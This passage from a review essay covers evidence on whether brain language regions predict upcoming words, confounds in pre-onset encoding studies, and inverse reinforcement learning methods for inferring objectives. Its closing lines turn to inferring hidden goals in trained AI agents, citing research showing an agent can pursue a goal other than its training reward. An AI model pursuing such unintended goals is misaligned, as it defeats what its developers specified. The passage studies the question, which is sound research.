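The trend among the largest models is less clear. A reviewer of an earlier version of *Scale matters* thought that the results might show a decline after 13 billion parameters rather than a plateau. *Scale matters* suggests that the largest models learn rare patterns of language that hardly occur in half an hour of speech. Researchers also disagree about whether size helps only because larger models have more units, which give a regression more predictors. Hong and colleagues reduced all the representations to the same number of dimensions and still found an increase, but a 2025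 paper cited in *Brain-Language Model Alignment* reports that larger models predict fMRI data and reading times less well once researchers control for the extra dimensions.

Next-word prediction and brain fit diverge more clearly as a model trains than as models get larger. In *From Language to Cognition* (2025), AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues tested models of eight sizes at 34 points during training, up to 300 billion tokens (words or parts of words). According to a review, *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026), brain fit peaked after 2 to 8 billion tokens and then levelled off or declined. Models normally keep improving at next-word prediction long after that. Brain fit followed the models' knowledge of linguistic rules (formal competence) more closely than their ability to use language for things like reasoning. This suggests that the brain's language regions and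 the models both represent the structure of language, which models learn early in training.

Supporters of a shared goal could reply that current models are too good at prediction to be the best match for the brain. Models predict the next word much more accurately than people do because they remember far more of their training text and of the preceding words, according to *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman* (2025). If the brain predicts words within human limits, the best match should be a model with roughly human skill, and further improvement should make the match worse. Reading times show such a pattern, with larger models matching them less well, according to evidence cited in *Instruction-tuning Aligns LLMs to the Human Brain* (2023). The same paper states that the correlation with next-word prediction that Schrimpf and colleagues found does not hold among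 recent transformers.

The reply makes the prediction hypothesis compatible with a rise, a plateau or a fall in brain fit. It would be more convincing if its supporters measured how well people predict words and said in advance where brain fit should peak. They would also have to explain why a model with the same predictive skill but a different training history should fit equally well.

### Why the middle layers fit best

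Later studies have mostly confirmed that middle layers fit the brain best. Hong and colleagues offer a more detailed explanation, suggesting that a language model works in two phases. In the early and middle layers, it combines words into increasingly abstract representations of meaning and context, useful for many tasks. In the later layers, it converts these into a prediction and loses some of what made them useful for other tasks. In larger models, the best-fitting layer comes earlier relative to the total number of layers. Hong and colleagues think this is because the first phase needs about the same number of layers whatever the model's size, so larger models have more layers for the second.

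On this account, the part of a language model that most resembles the brain is the least specialised for the model's objective. Activity in the later layers, which resemble the brain less, would be a better basis for inferring that objective.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Map Brain-LLM Alignment onto Cortical Semantic Topography*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) examined what the middle layers contain. They used sparse autoencoders, which are small networks that rewrite a layer's activity as a long list of features, only a few of which are active for any word. They extracted at least 16,000 features from each layer they studied in GPT2-XL and the newer Llama-3.1-8B. Another language model sorted the features into types, and people checked a sample. A semantic feature might respond to emotions such as fear, while a prediction feature tracks how uncertain the model is about its next word.

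They then used the features to predict fMRI recordings of eight people who had listened to 27 stories. Semantic features alone recovered 94 per cent of the best layer's encoding performance. Random sets of features with the same total variance did substantially worse. This counts against the idea that middle layers fit well only because their activity varies in more directions, which gives the regression more to use.

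The result supports the view that the brain and the models share information about meaning, but it doesn't show why either has it. GPT-2 acquired its semantic features by learning to predict words, because knowing what a sentence is about helps to predict how it will continue. The sorting was also imperfect, as human checkers relabelled 11 per cent of the features that the language model had called semantic. In an exploratory analysis, Guo, Wu and Yiu found preliminary signs that the brain also responds to unexpected meanings. If confirmed, this would be the kind of evidence needed to support the conceptual version of predictive coding.

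### Separating prediction from other causes of fit

All of these comparisons use unaltered models. Antonello (2026), in *Does the brain really know what word is coming next?*, argues that encoding results are correlational and need support from experiments that can establish causes. Researchers can run such experiments on language models by altering a model and measuring how its fit to brain data changes.

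In an early attempt to separate the effects of different kinds of information, Merlin (2022) altered existing models in two simple ways and compared the altered versions. The paper, *Language models and brains align due to more than next-word prediction*, concluded that gains in brain fit could not be explained entirely by better next-word prediction or by information about individual words.

Merlin and Toneva (2026), in *When Language Models Lose Their Mind*, trained models to predict brain activity poorly while staying good at modelling language. They compared these with closely matched models that kept their ability to predict brain activity. The existence of such models shows that skill at predicting words is not enough to produce a brain-like representation. It is also a practical example of what Braun and colleagues proved for simple networks, that the same function can go with different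 internal representations.

The misaligned models did substantially worse on a set of more than 200 tests of grammar, meaning, reasoning and other aspects of language. Along with their resemblance to the brain, they had lost something useful for language in general but not essential for predicting words. This experiment is closer to an intervention than any correlation across ready-made models, and its result favours Antonello and Huth's explanation. It doesn't rule out prediction as the brain's goal, because the misaligned models needed special training that no brain receives. Perhaps prediction usually leads to brain-like representations unless something pushes a network away from them.

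Further training on other material can also improve the match. *Divergences between Language Models and Human Brains* identified social and emotional understanding and physical common sense as areas where a language model failed to explain brain responses, and found that further training GPT2-XL on datasets about these subjects improved its fit. Schrimpf and colleagues had cited a case in which further training on tasks other than next-word prediction made the fit worse, so the effect seems to depend on the task. But in both cases the new training changed the material as well as the task. The material does matter, since *Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language* found that the resemblance to brain responses is specific to models trained on human language.

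Features can predict brain recordings even if they were not trained to predict words. Singh, Antonello and colleagues (2025) used AI to answer 35 yes-or-no questions about each moment of a story, such as whether it describes a journey. The answers predicted fMRI recordings about as well as a language model's much larger representations did. This encoding model has no next-word objective, so its success is fairly direct evidence that P(S | not G) is high for this kind of recording.

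A detailed review of the study in *Open reviews* (2026) describes weaknesses in the comparison. The language model had only ten words of context, and the better method varied between listeners. The questions also did poorly on recordings from electrodes, which track brain activity much more closely in time than fMRI does. A language model may therefore capture something about the timing or detail of language processing that the questions miss. It might be easy for a language model to match fMRI data without sharing the brain's goal, but harder to match faster recordings.

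Some evidence does connect the language regions with predictability. Researchers used an encoding model based on GPT to choose sentences that should strongly excite or suppress these regions, and the sentences had the intended effect in new participants. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* reports that the response depended mainly on how well-formed a sentence was and on its surprisal, which is the negative logarithm of a word's probability given the words before it. A word with a probability of 1 in 8 has a surprisal of 3 bits, and one with a probability of 1 in 2 has 1 bit.

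Because the experimenters chose the sentences in advance, this is a stronger test of the encoding model than predicting responses to whatever story people heard. But a region that only processed the meaning of each word after it arrived could also respond more to surprising words, because they are harder to fit into the sentence. A prediction has to be in place before the word arrives, so researchers might be able to distinguish the two by the timing of brain activity.

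## Brain signals that seem to anticipate a word

Electrodes on the surface of the brain can track its activity quickly enough to show what that activity contains before a word begins. In *Shared computational principles for language processing in humans and deep language models*, Goldstein, Zada and colleagues (2022) used such electrodes to look directly for predictions. Nine people with epilepsy, who had a total of 1,339 electrodes implanted for medical reasons, listened to a 30-minute podcast without being told to predict anything.

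The researchers represented each word by its GloVe embedding and fitted a separate encoding model for each electrode at each of 161 moments, from two seconds before the word's onset to two seconds after. If listeners predict words, a word's embedding should predict their brain activity before they hear the word. Averaged over the 160 electrodes that responded reliably to words, the fit peaked 150 to 200 milliseconds after onset, but it was already above chance 800 milliseconds before onset. A decoder that identified words from the recordings also began to perform above chance about a second before onset.

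A separate group of volunteers read a transcript of the podcast and guessed each word before seeing it. They were right 28 per cent of the time, compared with 6 per cent for always guessing "the", and they tended to be right on words to which GPT-2 gave a high probability (r = 0.79). Goldstein and colleagues concluded that the brain, like GPT-2, constantly predicts the next word.

Caucheteux, Gramfort and King (2023), in *Evidence of a predictive coding hierarchy in the human brain*, looked further ahead, using fMRI recordings of 304 people who had listened to an average of 26 minutes of stories each. They first predicted the recordings from X, GPT-2's activity for the current word. They then added X̃(d), its activity for seven consecutive later words, the last of them d words ahead. The forecast score is the improvement in encoding performance R:

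F(d) = R(X and X̃(d)) − R(X)

The score peaked at d = 8, about 3.15 seconds ahead, where including the later words improved encoding performance by 23 per cent on average. Without them, the correlation was at most 0.23, so the typical gain was no more than a few hundredths. The score peaked slightly further ahead in frontal regions than in temporal regions, which fits the idea that higher regions predict over longer periods.

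### Two words that usually occur together

Both studies found information about later words in earlier brain activity. But neighbouring words in a story depend on one another, so activity that reflects only the present word also carries information about the next one.

Suppose a 1,000-word story contains "Sherlock" and "Holmes" ten times each, and nine of the ten uses of "Holmes" come right after "Sherlock". An imaginary brain region that predicts nothing has an activity of 1 while the listener hears "Sherlock" and 0 during every other word. A researcher measures its activity just before each word begins.

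| | Activity just before is 1 | Activity just before is 0 |
|---|---|---|
| The word is "Holmes" | 9 | 1 |
| The word is anything else | 1 | 989 |

The region's activity has a correlation of 0.90 with whether the next word is "Holmes". An encoding model would correctly learn to expect an activity of 0.9 before "Holmes" and almost none before other words, so the region would seem to anticipate "Holmes". In fact, the regression is using "Holmes" to infer the word that usually precedes it.

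Most real dependencies are weaker than this one, but they come in many kinds. Neighbouring words may share a topic, as in "pine tree", or a grammatical feature, as in "he goes". A regression on thousands of words can use all these dependencies at once.

### The same analysis on systems that cannot predict

Schönmann, Szewczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Stimulus dependencies—rather than next-word prediction—can explain pre-onset brain encoding*, tested whether such dependencies could produce the published results by running the analysis on systems that contain the story but cannot anticipate it. They first repeated the original finding with magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures the brain's magnetic fields from outside the head. Their main recordings came from three people who each listened to ten hours of Sherlock Holmes stories. They found both of the signs that researchers had taken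 as evidence of prediction. A word's embedding predicted activity before the word began, and it did so better for words GPT-2 had guessed correctly, by 17, 25 and 46 per cent in the three listeners.

Schönmann and colleagues then replaced the brain recordings with the embedding of the word the narrator was saying at each moment. In a second control, they used the sound of that word, summarised by its loudness and its energy in eight frequency bands. Both signs appeared in both controls, even though a sound wave doesn't predict anything. They appeared again when the researchers analysed the podcast that Goldstein and colleagues had used.

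In another set of MEG recordings, 27 people listened to computer-generated speech. Neither their brain activity before a word nor the sound was easier to model when the word was predictable. The brain results thus matched the acoustic results even where one of the signs was missing. But this set had far less data per person and a cruder measure of each word's sound, so the agreement could have other causes.

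Goldstein and colleagues had anticipated part of the problem. In one check, they replaced each word's embedding with random numbers, so that related words no longer had related embeddings, and dropped repeated word pairs. In another, they removed from each embedding the information it shared with the previous word's. The brain results remained after both checks. Schönmann and colleagues applied the first check and a more general version of the second to the sound of the speech. The apparent predictions remained there too, so passing these checks is not evidence that a system predicts.

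The second correction can fail, as an invented case shows. Suppose "Holmes" always follows "Sherlock", "Watson" always follows "John", and the two pairs are equally common. Suppose also that the embeddings describe "Sherlock" and "John" only as first names. After a first name, the best estimate of the feature "this word is Holmes" is then 0.5, and subtracting it leaves 0.5 for "Holmes" and −0.5 for "Watson". The corrected feature is unrelated to whether the previous word was a first name, but it still depends on which first name it was. Since "Sherlock" and "John" sound different, a regression can use the corrected feature to predict the earlier sound, or brain activity that follows the sound.

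Schönmann and colleagues propose using the passive systems as a benchmark. Brain activity before a word would count as evidence of prediction only if the word's embedding predicted that activity better than it predicted the stimulus. Their MEG data did not pass this test, though they note that cleaner recordings from electrodes might. The test is too strict in one way, because measurement noise lowers the brain's score but not the sound's. It is also too lenient, because the brain retains the meaning and grammar of earlier words, which correlate with the next word in ways that a few measurements of sound miss. A brain that predicted nothing might therefore still beat the benchmark.

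### Comparing activity before and after the word

If the brain prepares for a word by activating its representation early, activity before the word should resemble the response to hearing it. Azizpour, Westner and colleagues (2026), in *Reassessing prediction in the brain*, tested this on the Sherlock Holmes recordings and on the electrode recordings from the podcast. They found the early effect in both, up to a second before the word began. The effect remained after they removed from each word's embedding whatever it shared with the embeddings of the previous eight words.

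They then trained an encoding model on activity at one moment and tested it on activity at another. A model trained about 300 milliseconds after word onset, when the response to the word was strongest, also worked before onset, but only within a narrow window that could explain at most 400 milliseconds of the early effect. When they also removed everything in the early activity that correlated with the later activity, this overlap disappeared but most of the early effect remained, so most of the early activity was not an advance copy of the response to the word.

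Azizpour and colleagues also adapted the forecast test of Caucheteux and colleagues. Adding the previous word's embedding to the current word's improved the fit immediately, but adding the next word's helped only once the listener had heard that word. Caucheteux and colleagues had used fMRI images taken every 1.5 seconds, enough time for about four words, and Azizpour and colleagues suspect that this blurring made the later words seem useful. They leave open the possibility that fMRI detects anticipation of a passage's general meaning, which MEG and electrodes might miss.

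The editors of the journal *eLife* called the evidence for the main conclusions of *Reassessing prediction in the brain* incomplete. One reviewer objected that the brain's prediction of a word need not resemble its response to hearing that word. The brain might represent the likely next words in a compressed or abstract form, then convert that representation when the word arrives. The comparison across time would then rule out only one kind of prediction. Another reviewer pointed out that the paper lacked significance tests and gave GPT-2 only 50 tokens of context, which could hide long-range predictions. That reviewer also doubted the paper's claim that the brain keeps representing past words, because listeners often recognise a word only as it ends and so are still processing it when the next one begins.

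Azizpour and colleagues accepted that the first objection applies to the comparison across time, but replied that their forecast test doesn't assume any particular format. If early activity represented the next word in any form that a linear model could read, adding that word's embedding should have improved the fit. This is a good reply, but the dependency explanation also predicts the lack of improvement. The next word's embedding can predict early activity on its own because it serves as a proxy for the current word, so it should add little once the current word is in the model. Without the missing tests, this null result is weaker evidence, and the analysis would not detect a nonlinear code.

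### The case that listeners do predict

Two of the original team's controls deserve more weight than the corrections that failed on the sound. In one, Goldstein and colleagues added the next word's random code to a model that had only the previous word's. This significantly improved the fit to brain activity before the next word's onset, which suggests that the activity contained information about the next word that the previous word did not supply. Azizpour and colleagues found no such improvement in data that included some of the same recordings. The difference may arise because each random code had only 50 numbers. A linear model could not recover everything about the previous word from these, so the next word's code may have supplied some of the missing information.

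The other control used words GPT-2 had guessed wrongly. The embedding of the wrong guess predicted brain activity well before word onset, but after onset, activity matched the word the listener heard. Goldstein and colleagues argued that this separates prediction from perception, since the guessed word was never spoken. But GPT-2 calculated its guess from the preceding words, so the guess depends on them at least as much as the real continuation does. A region that only retained the preceding words could therefore show the same pattern. The same objection applies to a check by Caucheteux and colleagues, in which continuations written by GPT-2 improved the fit almost as much as the real ones had.

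The early activity may still contain predictions. A reviewer of the final version told Schönmann and colleagues that dependencies can explain the effect but may not explain all of it. They replied that they had set out to examine what counts as evidence for prediction, and that this kind of analysis cannot separate prediction from dependencies. Since the early effect is likely even without prediction, it is weak evidence that the brain predicts.

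Schönmann and colleagues do not dispute other evidence for prediction. People read predictable words faster, and unexpected words produce a larger electrical response about 400 milliseconds after they begin. Both effects come after the word, so they are as ambiguous as the language regions' response to surprisal. Other evidence comes from before the word. In conversation, speakers take turns with so little delay that listeners must have anticipated what was coming. In an experiment that Azizpour and colleagues describe, electrical activity recorded from the scalp just before a highly predictable noun differed depending on whether the noun referred to something living. However, the experimenters had inserted a one-second pause before the noun, which may have encouraged people to guess in a way they normally would not.

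### Carrying information and computing it

Information about X in a system doesn't show that the system computes X. A barometer's readings correlate with the next day's rain, but the barometer only measures current air pressure, and the forecast is made by a person who has compared past readings with the weather that followed. Schönmann and colleagues make this point about encoding models, where either the brain or the researcher's regression may be doing the predicting. Decoders and probes have the same weakness, and a more flexible decoder may make it worse by finding subtler dependencies.

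One reviewer asked whether picking up the dependencies in language is the same as prediction. A brain that has learned these dependencies could use them to predict. But the sound of "Sherlock" also carries information about "Holmes", and no learning is involved. So to show prediction, researchers need brain activity that changes with what the listener expects when the words already heard give no clue to what that is.

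Natural stories make this difficult, and Schönmann and colleagues suggest using more controlled material. Researchers could teach people invented word pairs in which, for example, "river" follows both "kettle" and "ladder", while "candle" follows both "pillow" and "engine". Different listeners would learn different pairings so that chance resemblances between words averaged out. The researchers would train a decoder to distinguish "kettle" from "pillow" using only the brain activity before the second word began, then test whether it grouped "ladder" with "kettle" and "engine" with "pillow".

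The decoder would have no basis for doing this if the system only recorded the first word, and the same analysis of the sound should do no better than chance. If the brain anticipated the second word, the decoder should succeed, even if the brain's predictions looked nothing like its response to a heard word. Success would show that people can form such predictions after practice. Researchers would still have to find out whether people do so during ordinary listening, and whether prediction is what the language regions are for or only one of the things they do.

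## Estimating an objective from activity and behaviour

Some methods can estimate a system's objective without a list of candidates, unlike experiments that train networks on rival goals. They assume that the system is good at achieving some objective and use its behaviour to calculate what that objective would have to be. Researchers have seldom applied this approach to neural activity. The review *Embodied sensorimotor control* notes that many studies have modelled the dynamics of recorded activity, but relatively few have tried to find the computational goal behind those dynamics.

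Most of these methods build on inverse reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer chooses a reward and a program learns behaviour that maximises it. Inverse reinforcement learning works backwards from behaviour to a reward that would make that behaviour optimal. If a mouse always takes the shortest path to one corner of a maze, an observer might infer that the corner contains something it values.

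Formally, the world has states s, such as positions in the maze, and the agent chooses an action a in each one. The observer knows how likely each action is to lead to each new state, and knows the agent's policy π, which gives its action in every state. An optimal agent maximises the expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where r₀, r₁ and so on are successive rewards. The discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. Let Q(s, a) be the total the agent can expect if it takes action a now and follows π afterwards. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced the problem in 2000 and proved that π is optimal exactly when

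Q(s, π(s)) ≥ Q(s, a) for every state s and action a

Only the rewards are unknown here. Amin and Singh (2016) explain in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that each inequality is a linear constraint on the rewards, so the observer gets a region of possible rewards.

### Neurons as agents

Chalk, Tkacik and Marre (2021), in *Inferring the function performed by a recurrent neural network*, treated each neuron in a network as an agent like the mouse. The state is the pattern of active and silent neurons, together with any outside input. A neuron's action is to fire or stay silent, which moves the network to a new state. All the neurons share a reward r, which measures how useful each state is for the network's function. They maximise

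average r − λ Σᵢ I(neuron i; the other neurons and the input)

where I is the information that a neuron's activity carries about everything else, and λ is the price of that information. If the price is very high, each neuron ignores its surroundings and fires at a fixed average rate. The price also has a mathematical benefit, because it generally leaves only one reward that fits the activity.

For a network without outside input, the reward has a simple formula. Apart from a constant and the choice of units,

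r(pattern) = Σᵢ log [p(neuron i's state, given the others) / p(neuron i's state)]

Suppose two neurons are each active half the time and are in the same state 90 per cent of the time. When they match, each contributes log(0.9/0.5) to the reward, for a total of 1.18. When they differ, each contributes log(0.1/0.5), for a total of −3.22. The inferred function is to keep the two neurons in the same state.

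Chalk and colleagues tested the approach on three simulated networks. They optimised each one for a reward, then tried to recover the reward from the activity.

| Network | What it had to do | What the recovered reward predicted |
|---|---|---|
| 8 neurons with a two-valued input | Have exactly 2 neurons active for one value and 6 for the other | How each neuron's responses change if one value becomes rarer or some neurons die |
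| 7 neurons viewing 7 pixels | Signal whether at least 4 pixels are on | If pixels are rarely on, the neurons split into two types |
| 12 neurons in a ring | Have exactly 4 neighbours active together | If distant neurons lose their connections, activity forms two uncoordinated peaks |

In the pixel network, each neuron's response varied smoothly with the number of pixels that were on. The recovered reward had a sharp threshold at four pixels, which was hard to see in the responses of single neurons.

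The predictions matter because the formula returns a reward for any correlated activity, whether or not the neurons are optimising anything. The two neurons above might be correlated only because a third neuron drives both. Chalk and colleagues hypothesise that a circuit's activity adapts when conditions change but its function stays the same. If so, a correct reward should predict the new activity, while a reward fitted to a by-product such as this correlation usually should not.

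The ring network shows why this test is necessary. The number of possible patterns doubles with each added neuron, from 4,096 for 12 neurons to about 10³⁰ for 100, so larger networks require assumptions about the form of the reward. Chalk and colleagues tried three such assumptions on the ring. With all three, they recovered the true reward reasonably well over the patterns the network visited, but only two let them predict the network's activity after the penalty on information increased.

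They have not applied the method to a real brain, which might adapt only partly to new conditions. They also warn that the results could be misleading if a circuit is only approximately optimal.

### Fitting beliefs as well as rewards

An animal with ordinary preferences may still make a poor choice because it is wrong about the world. *Inverse Rational Control* (Wu, Schrater and Pitkow, 2018) therefore assumes that an agent acts rationally on beliefs that may be false, and fits its beliefs and rewards together.

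They simulated an animal foraging at two boxes, where food appeared and disappeared at random and a coloured light gave an unreliable clue to whether a box was full. The animal gained a reward of 1 for food, and lost 0.3 for opening a box and 0.4 for switching boxes. At each step, food had a 15 per cent chance of appearing in the first box if it was empty and a 5 per cent chance of disappearing if it was full. The animal wrongly believed these chances were 20 and 10 per cent.

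A simpler forager, which ignores the light and considers only the immediate payoff, shows how such a mistake can mislead an observer.

| Steps since it emptied the first box | Chance of food, according to the forager | True chance of food |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 15% |
| 2 | 34% | 27% |

This forager opens the box after two steps, when it first estimates that the expected food is worth more than the penalty of 0.3 for opening the box. An observer who wrongly assumes that the forager knows the true chances will infer a penalty of at most 0.27, because the observer mistakes the effect of a false belief for a difference in reward.

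Inverse rational control uses a long series of choices to separate a forager's beliefs about a task from its costs. It alternates between estimating the forager's changing beliefs and adjusting the assumed beliefs about the task and costs to make the observed choices more probable. Wu and colleagues used it to recover a simulated forager's model of the task and its rewards. *Inverse Rational Control with Partially Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics* (2020) extended the method to tasks with continuous movement, where it also succeeded with a simulated agent.

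*Rational thoughts in neural codes* (2020) added neural activity to the analysis of behaviour. The behavioural model estimates what the agent believes at every moment, and researchers then look for those beliefs in the neural recordings. Xaq Pitkow, one of the researchers, says in Baylor College of Medicine's *AI helps scientists understand brain activity behind thoughts* that they gain confidence if the modelled beliefs and their neural representations change in parallel. The "brain" was an artificial network trained to forage, according to an abstract of a talk by Pitkow, and the analysis recovered how it represented the task.

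This approach infers the objective from behaviour and uses neural activity to check it. As with brain activity before a word, the check is informative only if nothing simpler explains the activity. The forager's estimate rises with the time since it last opened the box, so neurons that only tracked time would appear to represent the estimate. The light can distinguish these explanations because it changes the estimate without changing the time since the last opening.

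In *NeuRL*, Kalweit, Kalweit and colleagues (2022) inferred a reward from the behaviour of two rats and trained a model to predict that reward from the activity of about 30 neurons in each animal. The rats had to hold down a lever for 1.6 seconds until they felt a vibration, then release it within 0.6 seconds to earn sugar water. From the predicted rewards, the researchers calculated when each rat would release the lever. The calculated release time fell in the correct 0.2-second interval in 36 per cent of trials for one rat and 44 per cent for the other, compared with 21 and 34 per cent for a network that predicted actions directly. The model also received the time since the start of the trial, so neural activity was not its only source of information.

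Kalweit and colleagues' method can find a reward that reproduces any pattern of behaviour, so the inferred reward's exact match to the overall pattern of releases isn't evidence that the rats valued what it described. A better test compared the effect of silencing one group of neurons in the model with the effect of real inhibition in four other rats. The responses were similar, which supports the model's account of what those neurons contribute to releasing the lever, though the experimenters already knew what the task rewarded.

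### Recovering an algorithm from activity

Raju, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Inferring Inference*, used only neural activity and sensory input, not behaviour. They assume that the brain estimates hidden features of the world, such as whether it has rained, by passing messages among related variables. The estimate for "rain" might raise the estimate for "wet street". Links between variables can differ in strength, but they all follow the same rule.

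They tested this on a simulated brain that encoded each of ten such variables across all 500 neurons. The method found the correct number of variables, because a model with ten best predicted activity that had not been used to fit it. The method also recovered the variables' changing values. After the researchers added a preference for simple rules, it closely matched the links and the rule.

They needed that preference because different combinations of links and rules can produce identical activity. In the simulated brain, one part of each message was 2 times the link's strength, and another was 4 times its square. Doubling every link's strength and changing both multipliers to 1 would produce the same messages.

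Weak stimuli did not reveal the nonlinear interactions and strong ones masked them, so Raju and colleagues recommend using a wide range of stimulus strengths. With plenty of data, even a general-purpose model with no links fitted the activity well, so a good fit doesn't show that a brain passes messages. The structured models did better when data were scarce, however.

In Marr's terms, this method recovers a representation and an algorithm. The researchers assume the goal is to estimate hidden features of the world, and the method does not show what the estimates are for.

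### Different rewards, same behaviour

Even a perfect record of optimal behaviour usually fits many reward functions. For example, suppose a corridor has three rooms. Moving from the first room to the middle one gives a reward of 0, and moving from the middle room to the last gives 1. A side door leads straight from the first room to the last and gives 0.6. Later rewards count as much as earlier ones (γ = 1), and each run ends only when the agent reaches the last room.

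Now give each room a number Φ, called its potential, and change the reward for every move from room s to room s′ to

r′ = r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

This change is called potential shaping. If the middle room has a potential of 5 and the others have 0, the reward for the first move along the corridor becomes 0 + 5 − 0 = 5, and the reward for the second becomes 1 + 0 − 5 = −4.

| Route | Original rewards | Shaped rewards | Total in both cases |
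|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor | 0, then 1 | 5, then −4 | 1 |
| Side door | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

An agent with either reward takes the corridor, but the original reward suggests that its goal is to reach the last room, while the shaped one suggests that its goal is to reach the middle room and stay there. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved that two rewards rank all policies in an environment identically exactly when they differ only by shaping, by multiplication by a positive constant, and by moving reward between the possible results of an action without changing its average.

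The difference can matter when the agent changes. If later rewards count half as much (γ = 0.5), the corridor is worth 0.5 under the original reward, so the agent should use the side door. Under the shaped reward, the corridor is worth 5 − 2 = 3, so the agent should still take it. An engineer who inferred the shaped reward and gave it to a less patient agent would get the wrong behaviour.

A more extreme ambiguity follows from Ng and Russell's inequality. A reward of zero in every state fits any behaviour, because it makes all behaviour equally good. Amin and Singh argue that this kind of ambiguity, like the choice of units, is unavoidable but superficial. For example, rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 lead to the same choices as rewards of 0, ⅓, ⅔ and 1.

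An experimenter can resolve other ambiguities by changing the environment. In Amin and Singh's example, an agent always heads for square x of a maze. It may care only about x, or it may also value square y, which lies on some of its routes. Moving the walls can reveal that the agent goes to y when x is at least 11 steps away and y is at most 4 steps away. These distances also indicate how much it values each square.

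An experimenter with complete control over what each action does could also measure how much an agent values each state. The experimenter first finds the agent's best and worst states by offering it choices between pairs, and then offers it a choice between another state for certain and a gamble between the best and the worst. If the agent is indifferent when the gamble has a 70 per cent chance of the best state, the other state is worth 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1. Amin and Singh proved that the number of environments needed grows only logarithmically with the number of states. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) also uses several tasks to narrow the range of possible objectives.

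These results assume that reward depends only on where the agent is. If it can also depend on the agent's moves, as in the corridor, then changing where actions lead does not remove the ambiguity from shaping, because the shaped and original rewards still favour the same behaviour. This may not matter to someone who only wants to predict the agent, but it leaves open whether the agent values the middle room.

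### A wrong model of the agent

The observer also has to assume how the agent turns rewards into actions. One common model is that the agent always acts optimally. Another, Boltzmann rationality, allows mistakes but makes worse ones less likely. The probability of an action is proportional to exp(βQ(s, a)), where Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards, and a larger β means fewer mistakes.

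Skalse and Abate worked out which errors in these models are harmless. For the perfect-optimality model, no errors are. The Boltzmann model still leads to a reward with the correct best behaviour if the agent's mistakes differ from those the model assumes, provided the agent's most likely action in each state is the best one. But none of the standard models can guarantee this if the observer is wrong about the discount rate or about where actions lead. This is a serious problem for inferring human goals, because people probably don't discount at a constant rate.

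*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) shows that very mild misspecification can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward.

Learning the model of the agent from the same behaviour does not solve the problem. A chess player who always loses could be a bad player trying to win or a good player trying to lose. Skalse and Abate (2024) report in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved that this kind of joint learning always admits degenerate solutions, even with a preference for simple explanations.

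### The agent's own model of the world

Knowing an agent's objective may still not be enough to predict what it will do. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) consider an agent that chooses optimally and correctly predicts the effects of its decisions in a familiar environment. They ask what an observer who knows the agent's objective can predict about its decisions in other environments.

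In an example from Bellot and colleagues, a medical AI chooses between two treatments to help as many patients as possible. Doctors then want to use it for patients who all take a second drug that fixes their blood pressure at one level. The AI might have learned either of two models of the world, whose equations imply the following recovery rates.

| Patients | Treatment A | Treatment B | The AI's choice |
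|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary patients, under either model | 40% | 60% | B |
| Patients on the second drug, under one model | 20% | 80% | B |
| Patients on the second drug, under the other model | 80% | 40% | A |

Both models fit all the observations. Their predictions differ for the 60 per cent of patients who don't naturally have that blood pressure, because nobody has seen how those patients respond when their blood pressure is at that level.

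Bellot and colleagues derived limits on what an observer can rule out. In this example, the smallest advantage that the AI could expect from B over A is

P_B(level and recovery) + P_A(level and no recovery) − 1 = 0.4 + 0.2 − 1 = −0.4

where "level" means that an ordinary patient already has the blood pressure in question. The observer can rule out A only if the result is above zero, which would require more than half of ordinary patients to have that level. Prediction therefore works best when the new condition is not very new. If the AI knows that something has changed but nobody can specify how, the observer can rule out nothing.

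These limits complicate the proposal to rank possible goals by how well they predict behaviour in new conditions. If the AI chose A for the new patients, an observer might conclude that it didn't want them to recover, when in fact it only had a different model of how blood pressure affects treatment. Testing it in more environments narrows the possible models. *General agents contain world models* (2025) proves that an agent able to pursue a sufficiently flexible range of goals must have learned a predictive model of its environment, which researchers can recover with limited error. This may not show which model the AI has in the medical case, where both models predict the familiar environment perfectly.

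The observer may also be uncertain about the objective. Suppose the AI pursues its own measure of health, which counts at least 90 per cent of recovered patients as healthy. The lower limit in the example then falls from −0.4 to −0.64. If the observer knows nothing about how the AI's measure relates to recovery, the limit is −1, and the observed behaviour provides no information about what the AI will do.

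### Which systems meet the assumptions

All these methods replace a list of candidate goals with assumptions about the system. Brains and AI models meet different ones.

| Assumption | Brain | AI model |
|---|---|---|
| The observer knows the possible states and the effects of actions | Plausible for an animal in a simple laboratory task, much less so for one brain region | Plausible in a game or simulator, but not for an agent using the open internet |
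| The system is optimal, or makes mistakes in a known way | Doubtful, since evolution and learning need not find the best solution | Plausible on tasks like those in training, doubtful elsewhere |
| The objective stays the same throughout | Doubtful over long periods, because needs such as hunger change | More plausible if training has stopped, though instructions can change what the model pursues |
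| The observer knows the system's beliefs or can fit them | Possible if the task has a simple, known structure | Easier to test, though unfamiliar conditions remain a problem |
| The observer can test many environments | Limited by the animal's time and the recording | Plausible, because researchers can run many copies |
| All units serve one objective, as Chalk and colleagues require | Unknown | Plausible when training adjusts every connection to improve one quantity |

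Inverse reinforcement learning usually assumes that the environment is known, which is a large assumption. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (2024) points out that the problem is underspecified even with this assumption, and that inferring an agent's whole mental state from its policy alone would be even harder.

AI models are the more promising subjects, mainly because researchers can repeat tests and change the environment. But meeting the last assumption in the table would not reveal the goal a model is pursuing. If training adjusted every unit to predict text, the reward recovered from the units' activity might describe text prediction, even when the model was using those predictions to win a negotiation. To find that goal, researchers would have to treat the whole model as the agent and infer a reward from its actions, or use probes to look for the goal in its activity.

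## Looking for goals inside trained AI agents

Developers know an AI agent's training objective but may not know the goal it pursues. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) showed that the two can differ even when the reward specifies exactly what the developers want.

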